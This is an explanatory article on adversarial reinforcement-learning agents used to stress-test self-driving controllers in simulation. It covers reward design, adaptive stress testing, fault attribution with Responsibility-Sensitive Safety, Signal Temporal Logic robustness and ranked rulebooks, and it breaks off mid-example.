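# Rule-Bound Adversarial Test Agents: Enforcing Ranked Behavioural Rules and the Trade-off Between Realism and Severity

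## Adversarial agents that learn to make a system fail

Adversarial testing looks for faults in an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, by placing it in a simulation with agents designed to make it fail. These agents may control other cars, pedestrians or traffic lights. They can learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Engineers can also give them rules to obey, such as a speed limit, so that the failures reveal faults in the system and not just unrealistic behaviour by the agents.

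*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual reasons for testing with adversarial agents. Autonomous systems are often too complex for a mathematical proof of safety, and real-world tests during development can be dangerous. In a mature system, failures may also be so rare that random simulation hardly ever produces one. An agent that learns from its unsuccessful attempts can find one sooner.

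Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep it at a set distance from the car ahead. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a controller on a simulated single-lane highway by training the lead car to make the following car run into it. The following car is the *system under test* (many papers call it the ego agent), and the lead car is the *adversary*. The controller sets the throttle based on the difference between the actual and set distances to the lead car and the difference between the two cars' speeds. A failure occurs when the distance between the two front bumpers drops below 4.7 metres, which leaves a gap of less than 16 centimetres because the cars are 4.54 metres long.

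### How the adversary learns

At each time step the adversary observes a *state*, which in this example consists of the distance and the two speeds. It then takes an *action*, one of three possible accelerations. Its *policy* is the function that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. An *episode* is one simulated run, from a starting state to a collision or a time limit, and its *trace* is the recorded sequence of states. The adversary also receives numerical *rewards* defined by the engineers. The simplest scheme would give 1 when the distance falls below 4.7 metres and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the rewards, so the lead car can learn to brake at the wrong moment for the follower without anyone programming when it should brake.

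What the algorithm maximises is the expected *return*, the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The agent therefore has a slight reason to prefer quick success. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count. This would be useless to the lead car, because the reward for braking comes some steps later, when the follower has failed to slow down in time.

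The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes value-based learning methods, which estimate how good states and actions are and derive the policy from those estimates, from policy optimisation methods, which adjust the policy itself.

Q-learning is the classic value-based method. It keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. The entry q(x, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, in which the adversary moves from x to a new state x′ and receives reward r, the algorithm corrects one entry:

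q(x, a) ← q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max q(x′, a′) − q(x, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the entry for "brake" in some state is 0.2. The lead car brakes, which does not yet cause a collision (r = 0), and the cars arrive in a state whose highest entry is 0.8. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the entry for "brake" rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.792 − 0.2), or about 0.5. Over many episodes, these updates spread the value of a collision back to the manoeuvres that led to it.

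The adversary must also try actions that look poor, or it would settle on the first strategy that works. It usually takes the action with the highest learned value, but with a small probability it picks one at random. An earlier version of the work, *Automatic Testing and Falsification with Dynamically Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019), derives a guarantee from this. If every action in every state has probability at least ε, any particular sequence of N actions has probability at least εᴺ, so a sequence that causes a failure will turn up eventually. But with ε = 0.1 and 20 steps, that bound is only one in 10²⁰ episodes, so in practice the method depends on the learned values to steer the search towards failures much sooner than chance would.

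A table works only when there are few states and actions. Deep Q-learning replaces it with a neural network that estimates q from the raw distance and speeds, and it reuses stored experience from earlier episodes, so it needs fewer simulations. Deep Q-learning still has to compare all the actions to choose the best one, so it suits a choice of three accelerations better than a continuous range of pedal positions.

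Policy-gradient methods avoid that comparison. The network takes the state and outputs, for example, the mean and spread of a distribution from which the adversary draws its acceleration. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, then shifts the network's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. According to Corso and colleagues, the estimates are noisy, training can become unstable, and the basic versions cannot learn from old episodes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular variant, limits how much the policy can change in one update. Actor-critic methods combine the two families by training one network for the policy and another for the values.

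### Searching for a sequence and learning a policy

Engineers looked for failures by computer search before they trained adversaries, and the older task has a name, *falsification*. A *specification* ψ states what the system must do, such as "the distance never falls below 4.7 metres". The simulator, with the system under test inside it, acts as a function f that turns a sequence of inputs x into a trace. Falsification means finding

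x such that f(x) violates ψ.

For the cruise controller, x could be a list of lead-car accelerations, one per time step. A search program generates a list, runs the simulation, measures how close the cars came, and changes the list to bring them closer. This requires no knowledge of how the controller works internally. The task is complete once one list ends in a collision.

A list of inputs is easy to store and rerun, but it is tied to the conditions in which the search found it. In a pursuit game from Qin and colleagues, for example, an evader (the system under test) flees a pursuer (the adversary) on a small square grid. The evader follows a fixed rule. It moves up, down, left or right, whichever takes it furthest from the pursuer, with a set direction as a fallback at the edge of the map. Because this rule involves no chance, replaying a sequence of pursuer moves that led to a capture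 will produce the same capture whenever both players start in their original cells.

If the evader starts from a different cell and the pursuer from the same one, the evader may flee in a different direction from the first turn. Replaying the pursuer's earlier moves still takes it to the cell where it made the capture before, but the evader will be there only by luck. A policy does better because it chooses each move based on both agents' current positions, including combinations that never came up in training. The trained pursuer caught the evader from about two thirds of the possible starting positions.

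Control engineers call the recorded sequence *open-loop* behaviour and the reactive policy *closed-loop* behaviour. The difference matters to a company that constantly changes its driving software and wants to test every change before merging it. Running a new search each time takes too long, and an old recording may miss its target because the new software brakes a little earlier, whereas a trained adversary can adjust. Qin and colleagues prove that the adversary will keep succeeding against a system whose behaviour stays close enough to the original, but the proof assumes that training has converged to the optimum, which deep Q-learning does not guarantee.

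The choice between a sequence and a policy is separate from the choice of algorithm. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to find falsifying inputs. Within a limited number of episodes, it nearly always succeeded more often than the older search methods they compared it with. They wanted the failing run itself, whereas Qin and colleagues want the policy.

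A policy also does not guarantee variety. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods for tending to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the worst. A trained adversary can have the same weakness. After training, Qin and colleagues fix the policy to the most probable action in each state, so each starting state yields exactly one trace if the controller is deterministic. Finding new failures then requires new starting states or retraining.

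### The constrained testing problem

If the lead car is allowed to drive backwards down the highway, no cruise controller can keep its distance, and finding a violation is trivial. The adversary therefore has its own specification, which in the example requires the lead car's speed to stay between a small positive minimum and the speed limit for the whole episode.

Qin and colleagues state the resulting problem for any number of adversaries. Let ψ be the specification of the system under test and φᵢ the behavioural rules of adversary i. Let s be the trace of the system under test, sᵢ the trace of adversary i, and read ⊨ as "satisfies". The task is to find policies for the adversaries that produce behaviour in which

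sᵢ ⊨ φᵢ for every i, and s ⊭ ψ.

A test run counts only if every adversary keeps its rules and the system under test breaks its specification. A crash caused by a reversing lead car fails the first condition, and a law-abiding drive in which the follower keeps its distance fails the second.

The problem may have no solution, because a good enough cruise controller might withstand every lead car that obeys the rules. That would be the best possible result for its makers. But a learning adversary tries only some of the lead car's possible behaviours, so finding no failure raises confidence in the controller without proving it safe.

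Taken literally, Qin and colleagues' statement also requires a policy that *guarantees* both conditions, whereas a learned policy meets them in some episodes and not in others. The statement treats all rules alike, but an order of priority matters when an adversary cannot keep every rule at once, or has not yet learned to, because the training procedure must then distinguish serious violations from minor ones.

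*Relevant Safety Falsification by Automata Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) responds to the same worry, that learned falsifiers may settle on behaviour that maximises risk but is irrelevant. It also proposes constraining them, but with a different formal device, automata.

### Success, severity, realism and avoidability

"The adversary works well" can mean at least four things, and papers often let one stand in for another.

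The *attack success rate* is the share of test episodes in which the adversary causes the defined failure. It depends on the starting states, on how strictly the engineers define failure, and on whether they count episodes in which the adversary broke the rules. In their 2019 version, Qin and colleagues plotted the episodes in which the lead car reached its goal within the rules separately from those in which it broke them to get there, and only the episodes within the rules are relevant to the constrained problem.

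*Severity* is how bad a failure is once it has happened. One measure is impact speed, and another is the margin by which a trace violates the specification, which engineers call (negative) robustness. The two measures can give different results. If the specification only sets a minimum distance between vehicles, a nudge at walking pace may violate it by about as much as a collision at motorway speed.

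*Realism* is how far a real road user could be expected to behave as the adversary does. A lead car that speeds up and slows down every two seconds may break no traffic law and still be unrealistic. There is also no finished model of ordinary driving to compare the adversary with. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe the behaviour of simulated road users as a fundamental challenge, and note that popular simulators still rely on simple rules or replayed recordings. A claim of realism therefore means little unless the reader knows how realism was measured.

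A failure is *avoidable* if a competent controller could have prevented it from the same starting situation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), which describes a method that searches for the most likely failures, gives the standard counterexample: an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment. This is severe and can be realistic, since real drivers occasionally swerve like that, but it reveals no fault in the car that is hit. Avoidability is also hard to test with a reactive adversary, because the lead car will respond differently to a better controller in the following car. The tester has to decide whether to replay the original manoeuvre or let the adversary try again, and the two tests may give different answers.

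In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) measured several of these quantities in one experiment. They attacked cars running adaptive cruise control and a lane-changing model, both in a single-lane platoon and on a multi-lane highway. The attacker was either a learned policy or cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples manoeuvres from a template and concentrates on the promising ones. The risk score combines the impact speed, the hardest braking and the distance between the victims at the collision. The last column measures how far the adversary's driving departs from a non-adversarial driver's, so lower values mean more ordinary driving.

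| Scenario | Attacker | Failures per 1,000 samples | Risk score | Divergence from ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Cross-entropy search | 528 | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 1.07 ± 0.77 |
| Platoon | Learned policy | 104 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.61 |
| Multi-lane | Cross-entropy search | 118 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.15 |
| Multi-lane | Learned policy | 155 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.17 |

In the platoon, the search program found five times as many failures as the learned policy. On the multi-lane road, the learned policy found about a third more, and the gap in risk was much wider than the gap in the number of failures. Chang and colleagues conclude that the learned policy's failures are more realistic. The averages lean that way, but the differences are small compared with the spread between runs, and four runs per method are too few to settle it. The researchers did not measure whether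 a better controller would have avoided the crashes.

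## What an unrestricted adversary finds

An adversary rewarded only for causing failures will tend towards the easiest failure to cause, which may involve no mistake by the system under test. Researchers first tried to correct this by penalising unlikely behaviour while still allowing the adversary to do anything.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues demonstrated adaptive stress testing (AST), their search for the most likely failure, on a collision avoidance system for aircraft. At each step the adversary chooses a disturbance x, which may be a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's acceleration. A probability model supplies p(x | s), the probability of that disturbance in state s. With E as the set of failure states, the task is to

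maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , provided that the last state lies in E.

Because the return is a sum, AST uses the logarithms of the probabilities, which add up to the logarithm of the product. The reward is

- R, a constant of zero or more, if the episode ends in a failure
- −d, where d is the distance by which the adversary missed, if the episode ends without a failure
- log p(x | s) at every other step.

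The discount factor is 1, because otherwise an improbable action late in the episode would cost less than the same action at the start.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to cars. A simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour, and the adversary controls the pedestrians' accelerations and the noise in the car's sensors. If an episode ends without a collision, the adversary loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between car and pedestrian at the end. The penalties for unusual actions are far smaller. In the three scenarios, the collisions found by deep reinforcement learning had total penalties of 62, 1.7 and 52 points. A contrived collision therefore scores thousands of points higher than a near miss, and the penalty for unlikely actions only affects how collisions rank against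 each other. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes this as a deliberate property of the reward.

The scenario with the 1.7-point penalty produced a useful failure. The pedestrian started four metres from the middle of the car's lane and walked almost straight ahead at a normal pace. The car hit them because its controller ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues blame the car and suggest making it look beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the adversary had to bend a pedestrian's path towards the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for those collisions and say the car's designer can learn nothing from them about what to improve.

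So the penalty worked when behaviour close to ordinary walking could expose a real fault. Otherwise, it selected the most probable of the useless collisions. This was partly because the pedestrian model assumed that people on average hold their course wherever the car is. Under this model, a pedestrian who walks into a stationary car receives no larger penalty than one who takes the same path across an empty road. A better model would help, but it would still measure how probable the behaviour is rather than who was to blame, and collisions that do happen on real roads, such as a driver running into the back of a waiting car, can be the other party's fault.

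### Twenty-five failures of one kind

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tests AST in a busier version of the scenario. Two cars approach the crossing in a single lane, the first at 11.1 m/s from 20 metres away and the second at 12.5 m/s from 37 metres. One pedestrian waits on each side and sets off at 0.5 m/s. A failure occurs when the lead car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. The search program was set to return 25 failures.

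With the generic AST reward, all 25 were the same. The lead car stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

The researchers next rewarded variety. They divided each trajectory into n segments and took the centre of each segment, cᵢ. The dissimilarity of two trajectories is the average distance between corresponding centres:

D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) Σ ‖c¹ᵢ − c²ᵢ‖

Each failure now received a bonus proportional to how much it differed, on average, from the failures already found. The search ran for the same number of iterations as before.

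| Type of failure | Generic reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Car too close to pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car too close to pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Cars too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures showed possible faults, either the lead car braking too little or the second car following too closely. But the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, because a pedestrian can walk into a stopped car in many different ways.

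Other experiments give less extreme results. *AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,000 highway tests with each of four methods that placed no limit on how the adversary attacked. It called a collision invalid if another vehicle drove into the tested car, rather than the reverse. Between 23% and 40% of the collisions were invalid. The share fell to 6% with the paper's own method, which rewards the adversary for staying where the tested car can still just brake in time.

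The definition of "valid" is generous, however. Most of the valid collisions followed a lane change by the adversary, and with the unrestricted methods the tested car had on average only 0.5 to 0.6 seconds between the adversary touching the lane marking and the impact. The restricted method raised this to 0.75 seconds. Many of the tested cars may have had no real chance to stop, even though they were the ones that hit the adversary.

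### Counting only the car's mistakes

Corso and colleagues also tried a remedy aimed directly at fault. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, is a set of driving rules designed so that no collisions would occur if everyone followed them. For a car travelling at speed v₁ behind another road user moving in the same direction at v₂, the minimum safe distance is

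d = max(0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b_min − v₂² / 2b_max)

Here ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum allowed acceleration during that time, b_min is the minimum braking it must then apply, and b_max is the hardest the road user in front can brake. The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst-case stopping distance. The last term subtracts the distance the road user in front covers while stopping.

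In the experiment, the response time ρ was zero because the simulated controller reacts without delay, and both braking values were 0.7 g. For a car at 11.1 m/s and a pedestrian who is not moving along the road, the formula gives 9 metres. A response time of one second would increase this to 22 metres, so the choice of parameters affects who is responsible.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways gaps. A situation is dangerous when both gaps are too short, and the car must then respond properly. If the gap along the road was the last to become unsafe, the car must brake at b_min or harder. If the sideways gap was the last, it must stop moving sideways. The researchers computed f_imp, the share of time steps at which the car's response was improper, and narrowed the definition of failure to

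E_RSS = { τ : τ ends in a collision and f_imp(τ) > f_crit }

where f_crit is a threshold that the tester sets. A collision in which the car did everything properly now counts as no failure at all. The new reward also replaced the distance between car and pedestrian with f_imp, to guide the search towards improper driving. (As printed, the formula subtracts f_imp and so would discourage improper driving, which is probably a slip.)

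They tested this in a separate experiment from the one with the 25 failures, using one car and one pedestrian. They trained an adversary with each reward, sampled 1,000 action sequences from each adversary, and kept those that ended in a collision. Under the generic reward, the most common kind of collision was one in which the car was not at fault. Typically, the pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car that had slowed down and was not drifting sideways. Under the RSS reward, every collision included some improper driving, and in most of them the car responded improperly for more than a quarter of the time steps. In a typical case, the pedestrian walked out in front of the car, which did not stop.

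A shift of this kind was to be expected because the reward and the evaluation used the same measure. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, used different measures. They trained a classifier on human judgements of which highway situations were dangerous, rewarded the adversary for producing such situations, and used RSS only to grade the resulting failures. In one of their two starting configurations, the median share of improper responses rose from 21% to 32%. This effect is smaller but is better evidence, although the human judgements and RSS probably share some criteria.

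### Selecting failures and restricting behaviour

RSS determined which failures counted here, but it did not limit what the pedestrian could do. Behavioural rules do limit what the adversary may do, and the two approaches give different results in two kinds of case.

Suppose a pedestrian runs across a motorway 100 metres ahead of a car that has ample time to stop but never brakes. This counts as a failure of the car under the RSS criterion. A rule that keeps pedestrians off motorways would exclude the case, even though the car's failure to brake is a serious fault. Now suppose an adversary keeps to the speed limit, signals, and changes lane five metres in front of the car, which brakes as hard as it should and still hits it. If the adversary's rules don't set a minimum gap, the crash counts as a success within those rules. It doesn't count under the RSS criterion, because the car responded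 properly.

The RSS collision in Corso and colleagues' experiment partly resembles the first case. The car failed to stop because the adversary had added noise to its sensors. The car's response was improper by the RSS definition, but whether the failure matters depends on whether real sensors ever produce such errors. A limit on the noise the adversary may add could settle that, whereas a criterion based only on the car's driving cannot.

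Engineers can also use both, with rules for the adversary during training and a test of the car's response afterwards.

### Several adversaries at once

With more than one adversary, trivial failures become even easier, since a few cars can simply surround the system under test and ram it. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, gave each adversary a goal of its own to protect. Its reward is

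r = personal reward + α × adversarial reward

where α sets the weight of the attack. In the driving experiment, the personal reward was for keeping to the middle of the road and arriving quickly, so an adversary that crashes also loses something.

A second problem is deciding which adversaries should receive the adversarial reward. If the tested car swerves away from one adversary and hits a rock while another drives along far behind, rewarding both teaches the second one nothing useful. Wachi's method therefore reruns the episode with the tested car and one adversary at a time. Any adversary that can cause the failure alone counts as a contributor. The method then tries the remaining adversaries in pairs, and so on up to a set group size. With many adversaries this takes a lot of computation, because the number of groups grows quickly. The method spreads each contributor's reward over the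 episode, giving most of it to the moments when that adversary was close to the tested car.

Wachi tested the method in a driving simulator on a two-lane, one-way coastal road. The tested car followed a reference path and kept its distance from other cars. It failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 episodes in which each car failed.

| Training of the adversaries | One adversary: tested car | One adversary: adversary | Two adversaries: tested car | Two adversaries: each adversary |
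|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.0 and 2.0 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 and 98.2 |
| Both rewards | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.5 and 2.9 |
| Both, spread over the relevant moments | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 1.7 and 2.1 |
| The same, for contributors only | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 3.1 and 3.3 |
| Full method | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 | 3.2 and 3.4 |

The pure attackers almost always succeeded, but nearly all of them also crashed. Adding the personal reward made them nearly harmless, and they regained most of their effectiveness only when the reward was assigned to the right moments. The full method, which also ensures that training includes enough of the rare episodes in which the tested car failed, reached success rates of 78% and 85% with hardly any crashes by the adversaries.

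The benefit of identifying contributors is less clear. With a single adversary, there is only one possible contributor, so this step should change nothing. Yet the failure rate rose from 42% to 66%, a larger gain than with two adversaries. Wachi does not report how much results varied between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

An adversary's crash rate measures only how often the adversary itself crashes, so a driver who forces others off the road and drives on would also have a low rate. Wachi nevertheless takes a low rate as a sign of natural behaviour.

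Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella argue in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* that having one central agent control all the traffic can produce unrealistic or even invalid behaviour, because real road users decide independently. MORLOT is one of the tools they criticise. Its single agent, as Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues describe it in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), chooses among 17 actions that adjust the steering and throttle of the car in front, the speed and position of a pedestrian, and the fog, rain and height of the sun. The agent can therefore make the pedestrian, the lead car and the weather hazardous at the same moment. In Giamattei and colleagues' replication, MORLOT caused about as many violations as random actions did (6.15 against 6.20 per run on a straight road, for example), but they attribute this to its rewards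 and its coarse table of states, not to central control.

Doreste and colleagues did not measure how often central control leads to invalid behaviour, and they could not compare central with independent control because their experiment had only one adversary, the car in front on a two-lane highway. They rewarded the adversary for driving well and for closing in on the tested car, and they ended the episode if the tested car overtook, so that the adversary could not learn to ram it from behind. Ten trained adversaries caused a collision in 95% of test episodes on average, compared with 39% for a car that acted at random.

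The cars started only 0.5 to 2 metres apart at 20 to 30 m/s, a gap they would cover in a tenth of a second or less. This helps to explain why even random driving caused so many crashes. But when the researchers retrained the tested car against the strongest adversary, it stopped crashing completely, so a controller could avoid these collisions. The retrained car slowed to the minimum speed of 20 m/s to match the slowing adversary. This solution depends partly on the simulator.

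### The argument for restriction

A test failure helps engineers improve the system under test if they can attribute it to that system, if it could occur on a real road, and if they can fix it. Unrestricted adversaries produce many failures that don't meet all three conditions, so engineers should restrict these adversaries.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "false rejection" when a test fails a car for not doing something beyond its capabilities, such as stopping within a distance its brakes do not allow. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a model of a careful driver would have avoided the collisions produced by three existing methods. The model would have avoided 7%, 21% and 45% of them, so most of these collisions were poor evidence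 against the tested car.

But attribution depends on the standard. With two other models of careful driving, the middle figure of 21% became 36% or 15%. The benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) never faults a stationary car but always faults a moving one that touches a pedestrian. It would therefore fault the car in the generic example from Corso and colleagues, where the pedestrian walked into the car's side and RSS found nothing improper.

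**Possibility.** Evidence from ordinary simulated traffic supports this condition. *AETHER* (2026) ran four driving systems through the same scenes twice, once with recorded traffic that could not react to the tested car and once with traffic that could. Reactive traffic lowered the rate of collisions that were not the tested car's fault by 0.28 per episode. The rate of at-fault collisions hardly changed (+0.04, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). Making the other cars behave more ordinarily thus removed many uninformative crashes and few, if any, informative ones. However, none of those cars was trying to cause a crash, so the result may not carry over to adversaries. Requiring that behaviour could occur is also less strict than requiring that it obey the rules, since real drivers break rules.

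**Repair.** The fault in the controller that ignored people on the pavement had an obvious remedy. The case for counting a failure is weaker when the remedy is simply to drive more slowly, because lower speed makes almost any collision less likely, and a car that is slowed enough is no longer useful. This condition also assumes that testing is meant to find things to fix. Someone estimating how often passengers will be hurt needs to count the unavoidable crashes too. Koren and colleagues give a related reason for seeking the most likely failure of any kind, which is that its probability is an upper limit on the probability of every other single failure.

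Even if all three conditions hold, engineers could leave the adversary unrestricted and discard the useless failures afterwards. This would have worked fairly well in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where the best unrestricted method still had 222 valid collisions after removing the invalid ones, compared with 270 for the restricted method. It would have left nothing in the two-car experiment by Corso and colleagues, because all 25 failures were useless. Restriction therefore matters most when the search settles on one easy failure and stops exploring others.

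Rules can also restrict an adversary too much. Li and colleagues warn of "false acceptance", where a car passes a test that did not challenge it, such as driving through a green light without having to change speed. An adversary whose rules keep it well clear of the tested car would produce almost only tests like this.

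## Writing behavioural rules and putting them in order of priority

Before a training program can use a traffic rule such as "keep to the speed limit", engineers have to turn it into a calculation that shows whether a trace breaks the rule and, if so, how badly. They often start from a temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (2023) describes a growing body of work that applies such languages to driving. Qin and colleagues use Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which handles measured quantities such as speeds and distances.

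### Signal Temporal Logic

The simplest STL formula compares a quantity with a number. A speed limit of 30 m/s, for example, becomes 30 − v ≥ 0, where v is the car's speed. Engineers can combine such comparisons with "and" and "not", and three operators add time:

- "always φ" is true if φ holds at every step
- "eventually φ" is true if φ holds at one step or more
- "φ₁ until φ₂" is true if φ₂ holds at some step and φ₁ holds at every step before it.

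Each operator can also have a time interval, as in "eventually, within ten seconds". In STL, the lead car's rules from the cruise-control test are "always at or below the speed limit" and "always above the minimum speed", and its goal is "eventually too close to the car behind".

*Robustness*, written ρ, turns the true-or-false answer into a number. It is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for driving systems, set out the standard definitions:

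- ρ of a comparison f ≥ 0 is the value of f at that step
- ρ(not φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ₁ and φ₂) = the smaller of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂)
- ρ(always φ) = the smallest value of ρ(φ) at any step
- ρ(eventually φ) = the largest value of ρ(φ) at any step
- ρ(φ₁ until φ₂) = the largest value, over all steps t, of min(ρ(φ₂) at t, the smallest ρ(φ₁) before t).

Suppose a car drives for five steps, one second apart, on a road with a limit of 30 m/s. Between the second and third steps, it passes a sign that ends the limit.

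| Step | Speed (m/s) | 30 − speed | Metres past the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 | −50 |
| 2 | 29 | 1 | −23 |
| 3 | 31 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 32 | −2 | 37 |
| 5 | 28 | 2 | 69 |

The robustness of "always at or below 30" is the smallest number in the third column, −2. The car broke the rule by up to 2 m/s. The robustness of "eventually at or below 30" is the largest number in the column, 3.

The score for "at or below 30 until past the sign" is the largest result across the five possible choices of t. If t is step 3, the car is 6 metres past the sign and its smallest margin before then was 1, so the result is min(6, 1) = 1. Step 4 gives min(37, −1) = −1, and step 5 gives −2. The first two steps give −50 and −23 because the car had not reached the sign. The largest result is 1, so the drive keeps the "until" rule by 1 even though it breaks the "always" rule by 2.

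The last calculation compared metres with metres per second. If the distance were in kilometres, step 3 would give min(0.006, 1), and the robustness would fall from 1 to 0.006. Changing the units cannot turn a satisfied formula into a violated one, but it can change the margin greatly, so engineers need to scale the quantities before comparing margins.

### Measuring a violation

The robustness of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment. A car that exceeds the limit by 2 m/s for one second has the same robustness as one that does so for an hour. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) discusses several other ways to score a speed limit. The table applies them to the drive above and to a second drive with speeds of 27, 29, 35, 29 and 28 m/s.

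| Measure of violation | First drive | Second drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest excess (m/s) | 2 | 5 |
| Time above the limit (s) | 2 | 1 |
| Time above the limit × largest excess | 4 | 5 |

The all-or-nothing score is the same for both drives, and a car that has exceeded the limit cannot improve its score by slowing down again. The first drive is worse when measured by time above the limit, but the second is worse on the other two measures. Engineers therefore decide what counts as serious when they write each rule, before they rank any rules.

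Some rules need a measure that STL does not supply directly. When a car leaves the road, *ScenicRules* scores the violation using the area of the car that is off the road and the car's squared distance from the road. The area stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so without the distance term, a car one metre into a field would score the same as a car a hundred metres in. For collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the benchmark uses kinetic energy.

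In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) score the violation at each instant, combine those scores for each road user, and then combine the road users' scores into a total. The engineer can choose how to combine the scores at each step, for example by taking the maximum or the sum. For a rule about keeping clear of other cars, the maximum gives the highest penalty to a single very close pass, whereas the sum can give a higher penalty to many passes that are only slightly too close.

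### Rulebooks

Rules can conflict. If a pedestrian steps into a car's path, the car may have to leave its lane to avoid a collision. Censi and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy introduced the *rulebook* to specify which rule takes priority.

In a rulebook, a *rule* is a function r that assigns every possible outcome a number of zero or more. An outcome x is a complete trace of all the road users, and r(x) = 0 means that x complies fully with the rule. No outcome is forbidden outright, because a car has to take one of its options even when all of them are terrible. The rulebook therefore has to rank every outcome.

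A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a *pre-order*, a relation "ranks no higher than" that satisfies two conditions. Every rule ranks no higher than itself, and if r₁ ranks no higher than r₂ and r₂ no higher than r₃, then r₁ ranks no higher than r₃. Two different rules can then stand in one of three relations, for which Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives examples:

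- one has strict priority, as avoiding collisions does over using turn signals correctly
- they have equal rank, such as staying on the drivable surface and respecting the direction of the lane
- they are incomparable, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals.

The order of the rules determines an order of outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ of strictly higher priority with r′(x) < r′(y).

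In words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

In a rulebook with two rules, declaring them equal or incomparable makes no difference to this order. Either way, neither rule outranks the other, so a gain on one cannot make up for a loss on the other. The choice matters in larger rulebooks because equal rules share all their relations to other rules. Anything that outranks one also outranks the other, which need not be true of incomparable rules. Engineers may also merge two equal rules into a single score, such as a weighted sum. They can later rank two incomparable rules either way or declare them equal, but the definition does not let them separate rules already declared equal.

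Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues require any two rules to be either ranked or equal, so no rules are incomparable. They compare trajectories on equal rules by the largest violation. In their example, lane keeping and the speed limit are equal. One trajectory's largest violation of these two rules is 0.1 and another's is 0.4, so the first is better. This method requires putting all violations on a common scale from 0 to 1, and the choice of scale implicitly weights the rules.

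### Three rules and four traces

Suppose an adversary driving a car has three rules. It must not drive into anyone (measured by impact speed), it must keep to the speed limit (largest excess), and it must stay in its lane (seconds spent outside it). The collision rule has priority over the other two, which are incomparable.

| Trace | Collision (m/s) | Speed (m/s) | Lane (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
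| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

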